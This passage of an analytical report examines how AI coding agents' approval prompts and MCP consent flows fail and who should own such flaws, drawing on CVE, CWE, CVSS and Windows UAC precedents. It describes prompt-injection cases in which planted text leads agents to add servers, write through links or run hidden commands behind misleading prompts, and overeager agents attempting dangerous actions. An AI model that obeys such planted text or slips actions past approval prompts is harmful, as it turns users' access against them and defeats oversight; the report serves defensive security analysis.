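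The specification supports each of these answers. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, so a server's developer can reasonably expect someone to be in that position. A client's vendor can reasonably expect the server to refuse what it shouldn't do, because servers MUST have access controls.

The server can't determine whether a person approved a call. Since July 2026, every request has had to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, but no required field records approval. Adding one wouldn't help much, because the server would have to rely on the client to report it accurately.

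| Where the report goes | Likely answer | When the flaw is clearly there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server | The client should have asked. | The server let the caller do something that the caller had no right to do, or accepted inputs it should have rejected. |
| Client | The user turned on auto-approval. | The client skipped a prompt that the user's settings called for, or something other than the user's choice turned the prompts off. |
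| Protocol | Asking is recommended, and the protocol can't enforce it. | A client and a server that both follow every rule still can't prevent the harm. |

The refund fits none of the entries in the right-hand column. The protocol comes closest, but the shop could have prevented the harm without any change to MCP. A triager at any of the three could therefore close the report in good faith. A CVE record has to name an affected product, and here nobody would agree that it was theirs, so another shop using the same server and client would get no warning.

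The server's developer can do the most without waiting for the others. The server can refuse refunds above a certain amount, or hold them until someone confirms in the shop's own system, where the agent can't confirm them itself. Under the July revision, the server can also respond to the call by requesting more input from the user, such as confirmation of the amount. This is weaker because it depends on the client supporting such requests and showing them to a person.

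A client that skips user approval is still responsible for doing so, since it can detect whether it asked. But a server that is safe only when every client asks for approval relies on behavior the protocol merely recommends (a SHOULD), and its developer ought to have known that.

### OX Security and the software kits

The same thing happened between real vendors in a dispute that OX Security, a software security company, made public in April 2026. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* concerns the official MCP software kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. These kits can start a local server as a program on the same machine and exchange messages with it through its standard input and output, a method called STDIO. The kit runs whatever command the developer supplies without checking what it does. If the program turns out not to be an MCP server, the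 kit reports an error, but the program has already run.

OX Security reports more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations, and says it ran commands on six live platforms. Downloads are a poor measure of exposure, though. In its technical post, OX labels a fixed command written by the developer as the intended use and a command taken from a user's input as bad practice, and only the second is dangerous in the way OX describes. Smimite, who checked his own company's MCP server, writes in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the report is worth reading but its headline is broader than the technical finding.

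The report combines two kinds of failure. Several were in web platforms where strangers, or anyone with an account, could supply the command. These involved no approval prompt and are ordinary vulnerabilities in the platforms. OX's table has ten entries with CVE numbers, though two entries share the same number, presumably by mistake. Three were patched at publication, one carried a warning, and six had the status "Reported".

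The dispute about consent concerns Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, VS Code and Windsurf, five coding tools in which planted text could lead the agent to add a server to the tool's configuration. The tool would then start that server's program. OX calls all five vulnerable, but only Windsurf received a CVE, because it was the only one where the attack needed no user interaction. In OX's test, the user gave Windsurf a prompt copied from a hostile website. Windsurf changed its configuration without showing the user what would change, and the program started at once. "No user interaction" therefore means that the user made no decision after submitting the prompt.

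PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls for agents, reports in *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)* that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic declined to call the behaviour a vulnerability because changing these configuration files requires explicit user permission. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* reproduces replies that OX received about the kits and the tools built on them, though the replies from Google and Cursor read more like summaries than quotations. The blogger is a critic of Anthropic and promotes his own agent software in the post.

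| Who replied | Reply | Who is left to deal with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, on the kits | This is how STDIO servers work, and the design is "a secure default" | The developer who supplies the command |
| LangChain, a library for building agents | Applications must validate untrusted input | The application's author |
| FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers | Starting a program is by design, "per the MCP specification" | The protocol's maintainers |
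| Google, on Gemini CLI | A known issue, with no CVE and no fix planned soon | Nobody yet |
| Cursor | By design, since the user must accept the edit to the configuration | The user |

The flyingpenguin post treats these five replies as versions of one answer, and nobody did plan to change anything, but each reply assigns responsibility to someone different. FastMCP refers to the specification, which calls for implementors to build consent flows. Cursor, an implementor, has a consent flow and refers to the user's click. Anthropic gave one answer as the creator of the protocol and apparently another as the maker of Claude Code.

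Anthropic has a good argument about the kits, which is that a function meant to start programs has to start the one it is given and can't determine whether the command came from the developer or a stranger. OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and proposed, among other things, a list of permitted commands or a flag that developers would have to set before running arbitrary ones. Anthropic declined to change the design, but according to the flyingpenguin post, it later advised developers in its security document to use STDIO adapters with caution.

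OX's own results count against the list of permitted commands. Flowise, one of the platforms it tested, already allowed only certain commands and stripped out special characters, but OX got past this in a single step. Another entry in OX's table also bypasses such a list. The flag is more promising. It wouldn't stop an attack by itself, but developers would have to state in the code that outside input can choose the command, and reviewers could search for the flag.

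The vendors' argument that users gave the coding tools explicit permission has to be judged on its own merits. It holds when the user saw an accurate prompt and accepted it, and OX getting a CVE only for Windsurf is consistent with that. But how explicit the permission is depends on the mode the user is in. If the client lets the agent edit files without asking, the user agreed to that mode but never considered the particular change.

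Even with every prompt switched on, accepting an edit is a different decision from agreeing to run a program. When a one-click link adds a server to the configuration file, MCP requires the client to show the exact command and warn that it will execute code. If an agent writes the same command into the same file, Cursor's reply suggests that accepting the edit is enough. The user may see the command among the proposed changes, but has to know that saving this file can start a program.

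The MCP specification could close this gap by requiring the installation dialog before any new local server starts, however the server got into the configuration. That would be much easier than turning the general SHOULD into a MUST, which would forbid the unattended modes that vendors now promote. The specification would still need to specify whether a client in auto-approval mode may answer the dialog itself. The current text requires "explicit user approval" for one-click installation but does not address whether turning on auto-approval beforehand counts.

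## How does established security practice treat flaws that need a user's click?

MCP lets each client decide whether to ask the user, so the standard can't determine whether a missing or misleading prompt is a vulnerability. Software vendors faced much the same question long before coding agents existed. Microsoft, for example, has treated the main Windows consent prompt as hardening for most of the prompt's history, but has recently tried to build one that it can defend as a security boundary.

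### The Windows consent prompt

Microsoft decides whether to fix a Windows flaw by asking whether it violates a security boundary or security feature and whether it is severe enough. Neither test depends on whether the victim clicked on something. If a flaw fails either test, Microsoft normally leaves it for a later version of Windows.

User Account Control (UAC), the feature behind the Windows consent prompt, is meant to prevent unwanted system-wide changes "without administrator consent", which sounds a lot like the goal of an agent's approval prompt. But Microsoft doesn't issue security updates for UAC bypasses by default, and it pays no bounty for them. It reasons that hardening features have limits by design, and that an attacker who gets past one must also have found another flaw or tricked the user.

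This position goes back to Windows Vista, which introduced UAC. In Softpedia's *Microsoft Top Vista Mitigations Are Not Security Features*, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich cites UAC as a feature that people wrongly believe comes with a guarantee. He had found the same belief among Microsoft's own security staff.

James Forshaw, a Windows security researcher at Google Project Zero, traces the problem to UAC's design. When an administrator logs in, Windows runs most programs with limited rights and asks for consent before giving a program full rights. But both kinds of program run under the same account and share its files and settings, so a limited program could change something that a program with full rights later uses.

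In Windows 7, Microsoft reduced the number of User Account Control (UAC) prompts by letting some of its own programs gain full rights without asking. Attackers learned to misuse those programs. Users could set UAC to ask every time, but few did. A public collection now lists 81 techniques for bypassing UAC, and Microsoft has closed some of them without officially acknowledging it.

Coding agents have a similar weakness, because an agent may be free to edit a file that another program later runs with all of the user's rights. This gives a vendor a fair reason to call its approval prompt a hardening measure and rely on a sandbox for real protection. That reason is weaker when the vendor's documentation has called the edge of the working folder "a clear security boundary", as Anthropic's did until mid-2026.

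### An attempt at a real boundary

Microsoft introduced Administrator Protection in Windows 11 version 25H2 to replace UAC's consent prompt with a mechanism it could defend as a security boundary. Windows creates a hidden second account, the shadow administrator, and uses it to run programs that need full rights. This account doesn't share files or settings with the user's regular account, and Microsoft's own programs can no longer skip the prompt.

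Microsoft asked Forshaw to examine Administrator Protection before release and assured him that it would fix what he found, because it wanted the feature to be a security boundary. He found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently, and Microsoft fixed all nine. By 1 December 2025, Microsoft had switched the feature off over a compatibility problem that Forshaw thought was probably unrelated to these flaws. Bypasses of Administrator Protection can now count as vulnerabilities in their own right. Mondoo's *Windows Administrator Protection Secure Feature Bypass Vulnerability* lists one with a severity of 7.8.

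Some of the nine were old UAC bypasses that Microsoft had never had a strong reason to fix. Forshaw had known for years about the behaviour behind another, but saw "no point reporting it" because UAC was not a boundary.

In a second post, Google Project Zero (2026) traced five of the nine flaws to a single mechanism that the new feature had inherited. Windows lets accessibility programs, such as screen readers, operate the windows of more privileged programs. It starts them without a prompt because some users need one to answer the prompt. Hostile programs could abuse this exception. Microsoft now runs accessibility programs under a restricted version of the shadow administrator's identity, which separates them from the user's ordinary programs.

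When a vendor turns away a whole class of reports, researchers stop sending them. If the vendor later decides to treat its prompt as a security boundary, it is left with flaws that it never recorded. This could happen to vendors that now close reports about approval prompts as informative.

Administrator Protection is a less helpful precedent for researchers who report misleading prompts. Forshaw assumed that an attack counted as a bypass if, among other things, it started a program as administrator with no prompt. He writes that showing a prompt "isn't considered to be crossing the security boundary", even though the prompt may not reflect what the program is about to do. He expects malware to keep getting administrator rights by pushing users to accept the prompt.

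Anthropic could cite this to support its answer to Wiz, since the user in Wiz's test also saw a prompt and agreed. But the comparison isn't exact, because Claude Code's prompt named one file and the edit changed another. The Windows prompt identifies a program and lets the user give it full rights, so the prompt can be accurate even if the program then does something unwelcome.

Administrator Protection isn't on Microsoft's list of security boundaries, last revised on 20 May 2026. But the list does include the separation between one user's code and data and another's, and the shadow administrator is a separate user. By moving full rights to that account, Microsoft may have put them behind a boundary it already defended. A vendor of coding agents could do something similar by running the agent under a separate user account.

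### Warnings that never appeared

SmartScreen, another Windows feature, checks files from the internet and warns the user before an unfamiliar one opens. It relies on the Mark of the Web, a tag that Windows attaches to downloads. Microsoft classes the Mark of the Web as hardening. It offers no bounty for bypasses and, by default, does not intend to fix them.

Microsoft has nevertheless issued CVEs for ways to bypass these warnings. In November 2023 it published CVE-2023-36025, with a severity score of 8.8. If the victim clicked a malicious shortcut file or a link to one, Windows opened it without SmartScreen's usual checks and prompts. Attackers were already using the flaw, which may explain why Microsoft departed from its default.

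The victim's click did not disqualify the report. Clicking a link is not the same as accepting a warning, and the user never saw the warning. Cursor reasoned differently when it closed Manifold's report, partly because the victim had to clone or open an attacker's project. Opening the project is like clicking the shortcut file. Accepting the trust dialog would have counted as consent, but the command ran before the dialog appeared.

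### Who decides that a vulnerability exists?

The CVE Program has its own rules for what gets a CVE, separate from Microsoft's criteria for what Microsoft fixes. The current version took effect on 25 August 2026 and defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also describes a vulnerability as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

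The definition has no exception for attacks that need the user's help. An implicit policy is enough, so breaking a documented promise to ask before writing outside a folder arguably qualifies, even if the vendor has published no list of boundaries.

The closest thing to a consent rule is the CVE Program's recommendation against treating a change from the default settings as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it and it is well-documented or commonly understood. This fits Anthropic's view that users who turn on accept-edits mode accept some of its consequences. A vendor would struggle to extend the rule to a single approval of a prompt that names the wrong file. The approval is also a choice an authorised user makes while the program runs, but its result would be hard to call "well-documented".

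The rules are stricter about default settings than about changes users make themselves. They recommend treating a default as a vulnerability if it causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, unless the default is consistently documented and widely known. Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default, so Anthropic can't rely on the rule about user changes. It has a better argument that the classifier's individual mistakes don't warrant CVEs, because the CVE Program advises against assigning CVEs merely because someone can get past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique. A specific error in the classifier's code could still warrant one.

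The rules also help determine whether a flaw belongs to an MCP server, a client or the protocol. If a specification can be used securely, each product that implements it insecurely should get its own CVE. A single CVE covers all of them only if there is no secure way to use the specification. An MCP client can ask the user for approval before sensitive calls, so a flaw in how one client asks would normally belong to that client.

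CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised by the CVE Program to assign identifiers, apply these rules. Many are software vendors that cover their own products. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to decide, which gives it a good deal of influence. If a vendor says a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree, but the rules have no equivalent for when a vendor says a flaw isn't a vulnerability.

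What happens after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public:

- **Public flaw.** The CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or stays silent, a Root, which is an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.
- **Unpublished flaw.** If the CNA denies that there is a vulnerability, the person asking for a CVE must go through the dispute process. If the CNA accepts the vulnerability but won't assign a CVE, another suitable authority can do so without a dispute.

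When a CNA still can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should lean towards assigning a CVE. The stated reason is that an identifier lets people discuss the issue even if they disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. Bug bounty platforms have no such incentive to accept doubtful reports. A report about an approval prompt might therefore be a good candidate for a CVE but a poor one for a payment.

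In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which advised suppliers to publish a disclosure policy and define how they triage reports and assign CVEs. Wiz had no such guidance on approval prompts from Anthropic's public rules.

### When the vendor and the finder disagree

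If a vendor closes a report, the researcher can still seek a CVE elsewhere. MITRE, the non-profit that runs much of the CVE Program, acts as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) of last resort. If the vendor is unwilling to request an identifier or can't be reached, MITRE will accept a request from the person who found the flaw, provided it judges the claim unique and valid under the program's rules. Other CNAs can also assign identifiers, as VulnCheck did for the Cursor editor flaw.

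CNAs also disagree with each other. CVE Board minutes describe a case in which one CNA challenged a vendor's decision on a researcher's behalf and eventually published the CVE record itself. Such cases may become more common. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* notes that the program has recruited nearly 500 CNAs, whose areas of responsibility increasingly overlap.

The process can also be used against projects that take reports seriously. The lead developer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, who posts as bagder, has described how a reporter escalated the project's refusal to MITRE. The curl team did not think the flaw merited a CVE "because of the circumstances". A refusal isn't necessarily wrong just because a reporter can appeal it.

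According to MITRE, most disputes come after publication, often because the supplier lacked a security process or because communication broke down. Under version 1.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, the objector first takes the case to the CNA that owns the record, which considers the reasons and may change the record. An objector who disagrees with the outcome can escalate through the Roots, up to a council of Roots. If the objection is valid but the CNA won't change the record, a CNA of last resort adds a "disputed" tag. VulDB's *CNA Rules* dates version 2.0 of the policy to July 2025.

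Under the CVE Program's current rules, whoever tags a CVE record as disputed must explain why in the record. Program members must show the tag and the explanation whenever they display the record. The tag doesn't withdraw the CVE, but a CNA can separately reject the record if it concludes that there was no vulnerability.

For approval prompts, a disputed CVE record would often serve users better than closing the report as informative. The record would name the affected product, describe what the prompt failed to show and give the vendor's reason for denying the vulnerability. A company could then decide whether to worry. But a CVE doesn't oblige the vendor to change anything, so users might learn of a problem they can't fix.

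### A name for misleading dialogs

A CVE record must include the type or cause of the vulnerability, and the CVE Program recommends using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) for this. MITRE maintains CWE, a catalogue of the kinds of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. Several entries concern the information a program gives its user.

CWE-451, "User Interface (UI) Misrepresentation of Critical Information", covers interfaces that let an attacker obscure or fake information the user needs. GhostApproval is classified as CWE-451. One method the entry describes is using a long name or extra blank space to push the dangerous part out of view. Checkmarx's attack on Claude Code did almost the same thing with a long command.

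| CWE entry | The fault | A similar case involving an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CWE-356 | The program doesn't warn the user before an unsafe action | Augment wrote through a link without asking |
| CWE-357 | The program warns the user, but the warning is too easy to miss | In Adversa's test with a private key, Claude Code showed the real destination only in a second option |
| CWE-451 | The program misrepresents or obscures critical information | Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity showed a link's location instead of the file it pointed to |
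| CWE-1021 | The program fails to stop another page or layer from covering or framing its interface | Clickjacking, which Anthropic's bounty policy excludes only on pages with no sensitive actions |

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogue classed misleading interfaces as software weaknesses well before coding agents existed, which weakens any general claim that a misleading prompt is only the user's problem. But a program can contain a weakness without having a vulnerability. Someone must show that an attacker can exploit the weakness with a real effect on security. For example, a typo in a dialog might misrepresent something without giving an attacker any advantage.

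The catalogue is also unreliable for counting precedents, because people classify similar faults differently. Anthropic's September 2025 advisory was about an unclear trust dialog, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2025) labels it "Code Injection", so a search for CWE-451 alone would miss it.

### What a click does to the score

CVSS, the standard severity score, has a user interaction metric that records whether an attacker can succeed alone or needs another person to do something. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* gives both versions of the metric. The older one has two values, "none" and "required", and the newer one divides required interaction into "passive" and "active".

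The effect is easiest to see in CVSS version 3.1, defined in the *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over a network, with no special difficulty and no account on the target. The flaw causes a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but only within the part of the system that the vulnerable program controls. For such a flaw, the base score is the sum of an impact figure and an exploitability figure, rounded up to one decimal place.

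Impact is the same whether or not anyone clicks. The weight for a high loss is 0.56, and it applies three times:

6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

Exploitability multiplies a constant by the weights for network access (0.85), low complexity (0.77), no privileges (0.85) and user interaction. The last weight is 0.85 if the attack needs no interaction and 0.62 if it does:

- No interaction: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The total is 9.76, which rounds up to **9.8**.
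- Interaction required: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84. The total is 8.71, which rounds up to **8.8**.

The click lowers the rating from critical to high, which can affect how quickly a vendor responds or how much it pays, but 8.8 is still a serious score. If the attacker has to work through something on the victim's machine, such as a downloaded project, a scorer may choose local access instead of network access. The score is then 8.4 without the click and 7.8 with it, a difference of only 0.6 points.

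Version 3.1 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* doesn't distinguish between types of user interaction, so clicking a link counts the same as reading a clear warning and overriding it. Version 4.0 (2023) separates passive from active interaction. Passive interaction is limited and involuntary, and doesn't require the user to undermine the product's protections. One of FIRST's examples is running an application that calls a malicious program planted on the system, which closely resembles the Cursor editor flaw. Active interaction requires specific, conscious steps, such as accepting a prompt or security warning before taking an action.

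According to Positive Technologies, Anthropic's September 2025 advisory received a score of 8.7 under version 4.0, with passive interaction. Anthropic didn't publish the other two scores in the table, which come from recalculating the same vector (the string of metric values behind the score) with only the user interaction value changed.

| User interaction | CVSS 4.0 score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.3 |
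| Passive (as published) | 8.7 |
| Active | 8.6 |

The gap between none and passive is 0.6, compared with only 0.1 between passive and active. Version 4.0 sorts flaws into groups with similar severity and then makes smaller adjustments within each group, rather than simply multiplying weights. A flaw that attackers can exploit over a network with no account and no interaction belongs to the most exposed group. Requiring either kind of interaction moves it to the next group. Whether the user acted knowingly therefore makes little difference to the score, even though most of the dispute about approval prompts is about that question.

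The choice of "passive" is debatable. The user had to select "Yes, proceed" in the trust dialog, which looks like accepting a prompt and would make the interaction active. But the dialog was unclear about what it allowed, so a user who accepted it wasn't knowingly giving up any protection. The scorer may have considered such a click closer to an involuntary act, though the advisory doesn't explain the choice.

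FIRST presents CVSS as a way to describe the severity of vulnerabilities, and the user interaction metric assumes that a vulnerability exists, so neither version helps someone decide whether a report describes one. If Anthropic says that an approved edit is outside its threat model, a researcher can't refute that by calculating a score of 8.6. The researcher can, however, reject the narrower argument that a flaw can't be a vulnerability because it needs a click. If that were true, the metric would need only the value "none".

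FIRST also tells scorers to assume that the product is in whatever configuration the attack needs. They should therefore score a flaw that works only in accept-edits mode as if the mode were on, so the prompts that the mode removes can't count as user interaction. The flaw may then score higher than a similar one in Manual mode, because nobody has to approve the edit. A company that has disabled accept-edits mode on its own machines can account for that with CVSS's environmental metrics, which adjust the score for a particular organisation.

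## Does a click make the outcome the user's responsibility?

A severity score assumes that a vulnerability exists, which is what a vendor denies when it closes a report because the user agreed. The vendor's reasoning therefore needs a separate test. No vendor has set it out formally, but Anthropic's documentation and its reply to Wiz add up to roughly this argument:

1. The agent has no authority except the user's own.
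2. The client asked the user before the agent acted.
3. The user's answer covered what the agent then did.
4. So nothing crossed a security boundary, and the outcome is the user's responsibility.

Anthropic states on its security page that "Claude Code only has the permissions you grant it," and it told Wiz that the user had trusted the folder and then confirmed the edit. *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, a newsletter post that criticised Anthropic's handling of the report, still calls this position coherent. When all three premises hold, it is hard to say what the vendor should fix, but in many of the closed reports at least one of them doesn't.

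### Trusting a folder and running a build script

The vendors' best comparison is with running a build script. A developer who runs a downloaded project's build script lets it do anything the developer's account can do. If the script steals the developer's keys, the fault lies with whoever wrote it, and perhaps with the developer for running it. People don't report this as a vulnerability in the program that started the script, because that program is meant to run scripts. A coding agent with a trust dialog arguably does better, since most build tools don't ask for approval.

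Adversa AI agrees that agents inherited this habit. It describes a convention among developers that opening a project means consenting to whatever commands the project runs. Adversa accepts this convention when someone reviews the commands before allowing them. It objects when nobody does, either because the agent is working unattended on a stranger's proposed change or because a busy developer, on the latest of dozens of downloads that day, approves a general prompt without reading it.

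The developer's intent also differs. Someone who runs a build script has decided to execute the project's code and can read the script first, while someone who opens a folder in an agent may only want an explanation of its contents. Accepting the trust dialog gives the project permission to execute code, so the dialog needs to make that clear. Reading the project's configuration may not help either. Adversa points out that the setting behind TrustFall, which let a project approve its own MCP servers, has a name that "reads like a feature toggle".

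The comparison is therefore fair to a developer who already knows that trusting a folder can start programs. It is less fair to someone who has to learn this from the dialog, and it doesn't apply on a build server where no dialog appears.

### Whose wishes is the agent carrying out?

The premise about authority is true in a narrow sense. The agent runs under the user's account, and the attacks on approval prompts mostly misused rights the user already had. But access and authority differ. An employee with a company credit card can buy anything the card will cover, though the company has authorised only some of those purchases.

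Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the auto mode classifier, lists prompt injection as one of four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. In this attack, planted text redirects the agent, in the post's words, "from the user's task toward the attacker's". Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses one person's access to serve another. Critics can therefore object that the harm isn't the user's act.

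Vendors have a good reply to this objection. Approval prompts exist so that users can reject agent proposals they don't want. A user who reads an accurate prompt and approves it has adopted the proposal, wherever it came from.

A vendor can't treat a user's request for a task as authorisation for a harmful action, so it has to rely on the approval prompt alone. The user reads that prompt with their own request in mind. A developer who has just asked an agent to set up a project expects a request to edit a settings file, so an attacker's edit looks like the next step in the developer's own task.

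Anthropic sets a stricter standard of authority for its classifier, instructing it to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, for example, the classifier should block a mass deletion on the shared server, since the user may have meant only their local copies. Anthropic also instructs the classifier to judge an action by its real effect rather than by how the command looks.

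In a test on 52 dangerous actions that overeager agents had actually attempted, the classifier let 17% through. Anthropic found that in these misses the classifier had usually detected the danger but accepted "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether the user had consented to everything the action would affect.

That is close to Wiz's complaint about the GhostApproval prompt, where the user's approval of one edit was treated as consent to another. Anthropic could answer that a classifier should be cautious because a false alarm usually leads to only one retry, whereas calling something a vulnerability means admitting that the product did not work as promised. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that Anthropic counts it as an error when its classifier interprets consent too generously, yet relies on a similar interpretation when it closes a report.

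### What a careful user could have refused

Imagining a user who reads every prompt with full attention makes the premises about asking and answering easier to test. That user could stop some of the reported attacks but not others.

| Prompt | Example | What a careful user could have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, answered carelessly | Checkmarx's first test, in which Claude Code displayed the command | Read the command and refused it |
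| True but vague | The TrustFall trust dialog in Claude Code, which did not mention MCP servers | Refused, but only by knowing or guessing what the wording left out |
| False | Claude Code's GhostApproval prompt, which named the wrong file | Nothing, because the edit on display looked harmless |
| Shown after the act | Windsurf's Accept and Reject buttons | Undone a change that an attacker might already have used |

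When the prompt is accurate, the vendors' argument holds. The user had the facts and the chance to refuse, and being tired or in a hurry doesn't change what they agreed to. The vendor may still deserve criticism for asking so often that people stop reading, but correcting any single prompt wouldn't solve that. Checkmarx's long command is a borderline case. The dialog contained the full text, but the hostile part was out of view, so the prompt's accuracy depends on whether one judges the whole text or only what fits on the screen.

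A vague prompt is harder to judge, because the vendor hasn't told the user anything untrue. The vendor can safely leave out what every developer knows, but not something peculiar to the product, which only the vendor could have told the user. Anthropic treats a yes to the trust dialog as blanket consent. People can and often do give blanket consent, but they have to know they are giving it. The branch-switching report raises the same problem, since users may not know that their consent covers later changes to the folder.

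SecurityWeek called it debatable whether uninformed consent is legal consent. That question matters for lawsuits, but Anthropic's replies were about its threat model, and a triage team can decide whether a prompt was clear without answering it.

The argument that a click makes the user responsible fails when the prompt is false, because the user agreed to a different action from the one that followed. Reading the prompt more carefully doesn't help and, if anything, gives the user better grounds to approve, since the edit described there is harmless.

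An edit prompt that names the wrong file is a problem even if the user has already accepted the trust dialog. Anthropic could argue that accepting it meant vouching for everything in the folder, including the link, so the edit prompt is there only to catch the agent's own mistakes. But the prompt can't catch those either, because an agent that accidentally wrote through an innocent link would produce the same misleading request.

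This reading also conflicts with Anthropic's security page, which lists the approval requirement among its core protections against prompt injection. Anthropic therefore tells users that the approval prompt protects them from an attacker's text as well as from the agent's own mistakes. Some of that text comes from web pages and bug reports, which users don't vouch for by trusting a folder.

The vendor is also the only party that can correct the approval prompt. Users could inspect the file themselves before answering, but the prompt is of little use if they have to check it every time. Vendors can fairly reply that some of the dialog comes from the model, which planted text can influence, but they still decide what to display and how much weight to give it.

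Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages and its descriptions of tool calls from its classifier, so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". Claude Code's approval dialog does include a one-line description of the action, which Checkmarx found an attacker could influence. Anthropic has a practical reason for the difference, since a person can't analyse a long command as quickly as a model can and may need a summary. But the classifier shows that the client can separate the command that will run from the agent's account of it.

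The vendors' argument has a more basic flaw when the prompt appears after the act, because the client acted without asking. The newsletter post's author, who runs a security consultancy, writes that a dialog like Windsurf's "isn't a gate. It's an apology." He argues more generally that an approval prompt is a real trust boundary only if it shows the person the truth when they decide.

In auto mode, there is often no approval prompt. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another default. A vendor can still argue that the user accepted the classifier as a substitute for prompts. That argument is reasonable when the user chose auto mode, but weaker when they only saw a notice and kept working.

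### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 and reports in its engineering post on the feature that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% without explaining the difference, which may come from the period measured or the method of counting. Anthropic takes both figures as signs that people approve by habit.

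However, a high approval rate doesn't show how often users wrongly approve requests. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, three of them dangerous. A user who refuses exactly those three has the same 97% approval rate as a user who approves them and refuses three harmless ones, even though the first user made no mistakes.

The August post offers two better kinds of evidence. The first is a comparison with plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude Code also asks users to approve. Users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently don't approve everything. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so the gap in rejection rates doesn't measure how carefully they check for danger.

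The second is an experiment that counted wrong approvals directly. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. By Anthropic's counts, 110 commands would have got past both the testers and the classifier. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

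Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could hurt them. Developers whose own keys were at risk might be more careful, but the decline over a session would still be a problem.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people may choose different modes for different kinds of work, so the comparison can't show that approval prompts caused the gap. It does show that a fair amount of harm got through manual approval.

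Mindgard and Immersive want vendors to ask for approval again whenever a project's configuration changes. These findings give vendors a good reason not to, if every extra prompt makes the next one less effective. Asking again may add few prompts, though, since Mindgard expects such changes to be rare. Fatigue also doesn't justify an inaccurate prompt, because showing the correct file in an existing prompt doesn't add another one.

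The findings also weaken the advice to review commands carefully. About six in seven of Anthropic's testers approved a visibly dangerous command. Anthropic can still hold users responsible for reviewing commands, but it can't expect their review to protect them very well. Anthropic also doesn't always treat a user's permission as final. Almost half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow nearly anything. Auto mode sets the broadest ones aside so the classifier can check commands the user had approved in advance.

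*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) offers independent evidence from a survey of developers who use coding agents. The researchers ran the survey in August and September 2026 and recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a paid survey site. Of 583 submissions, they kept 203 after removing incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously fast and otherwise doubtful ones. Claude Code was the most widely used agent in the sample.

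In one survey, 203 developers reported how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. 64% often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Of the 201 developers who answered a question about security or privacy incidents involving agents, 147 knew of at least one incident or worrying practice. Surprisingly, 70% of those 147 often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported knowing of none.

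Wu and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio. Among the aware developers, 103 often approved without close review and 44 did not, which gives odds of about 2.3. Among the unaware, 20 did and 26 did not, which gives odds of about 0.8, so the ratio between the two groups is about 3. After adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how the researchers had recruited them, the ratio was 2.76. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.32 to 5.78, so the link could be modest or very strong. (The ratio doesn't mean that aware developers were 2.76 times as likely to skip a close look. The shares were 70% and 43%.)

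The study relied on self-reports and surveyed each developer only once, so it can't show whether hearing about incidents came before the habit or after it. People who approve quickly may run into more trouble. Wu and colleagues also call approving without close review "a reported habit, not a mistake", since quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be sensible. They didn't ask about lists of pre-approved commands, which affect how many prompts a developer sees. When they analysed their two recruitment channels separately, some estimates from the social media and referral group were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

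The survey doesn't support the assumption that users who know the risks will check more closely, although it doesn't prove that warnings are useless. Vendors rely on this assumption when they answer a report by adding a paragraph to their documentation.

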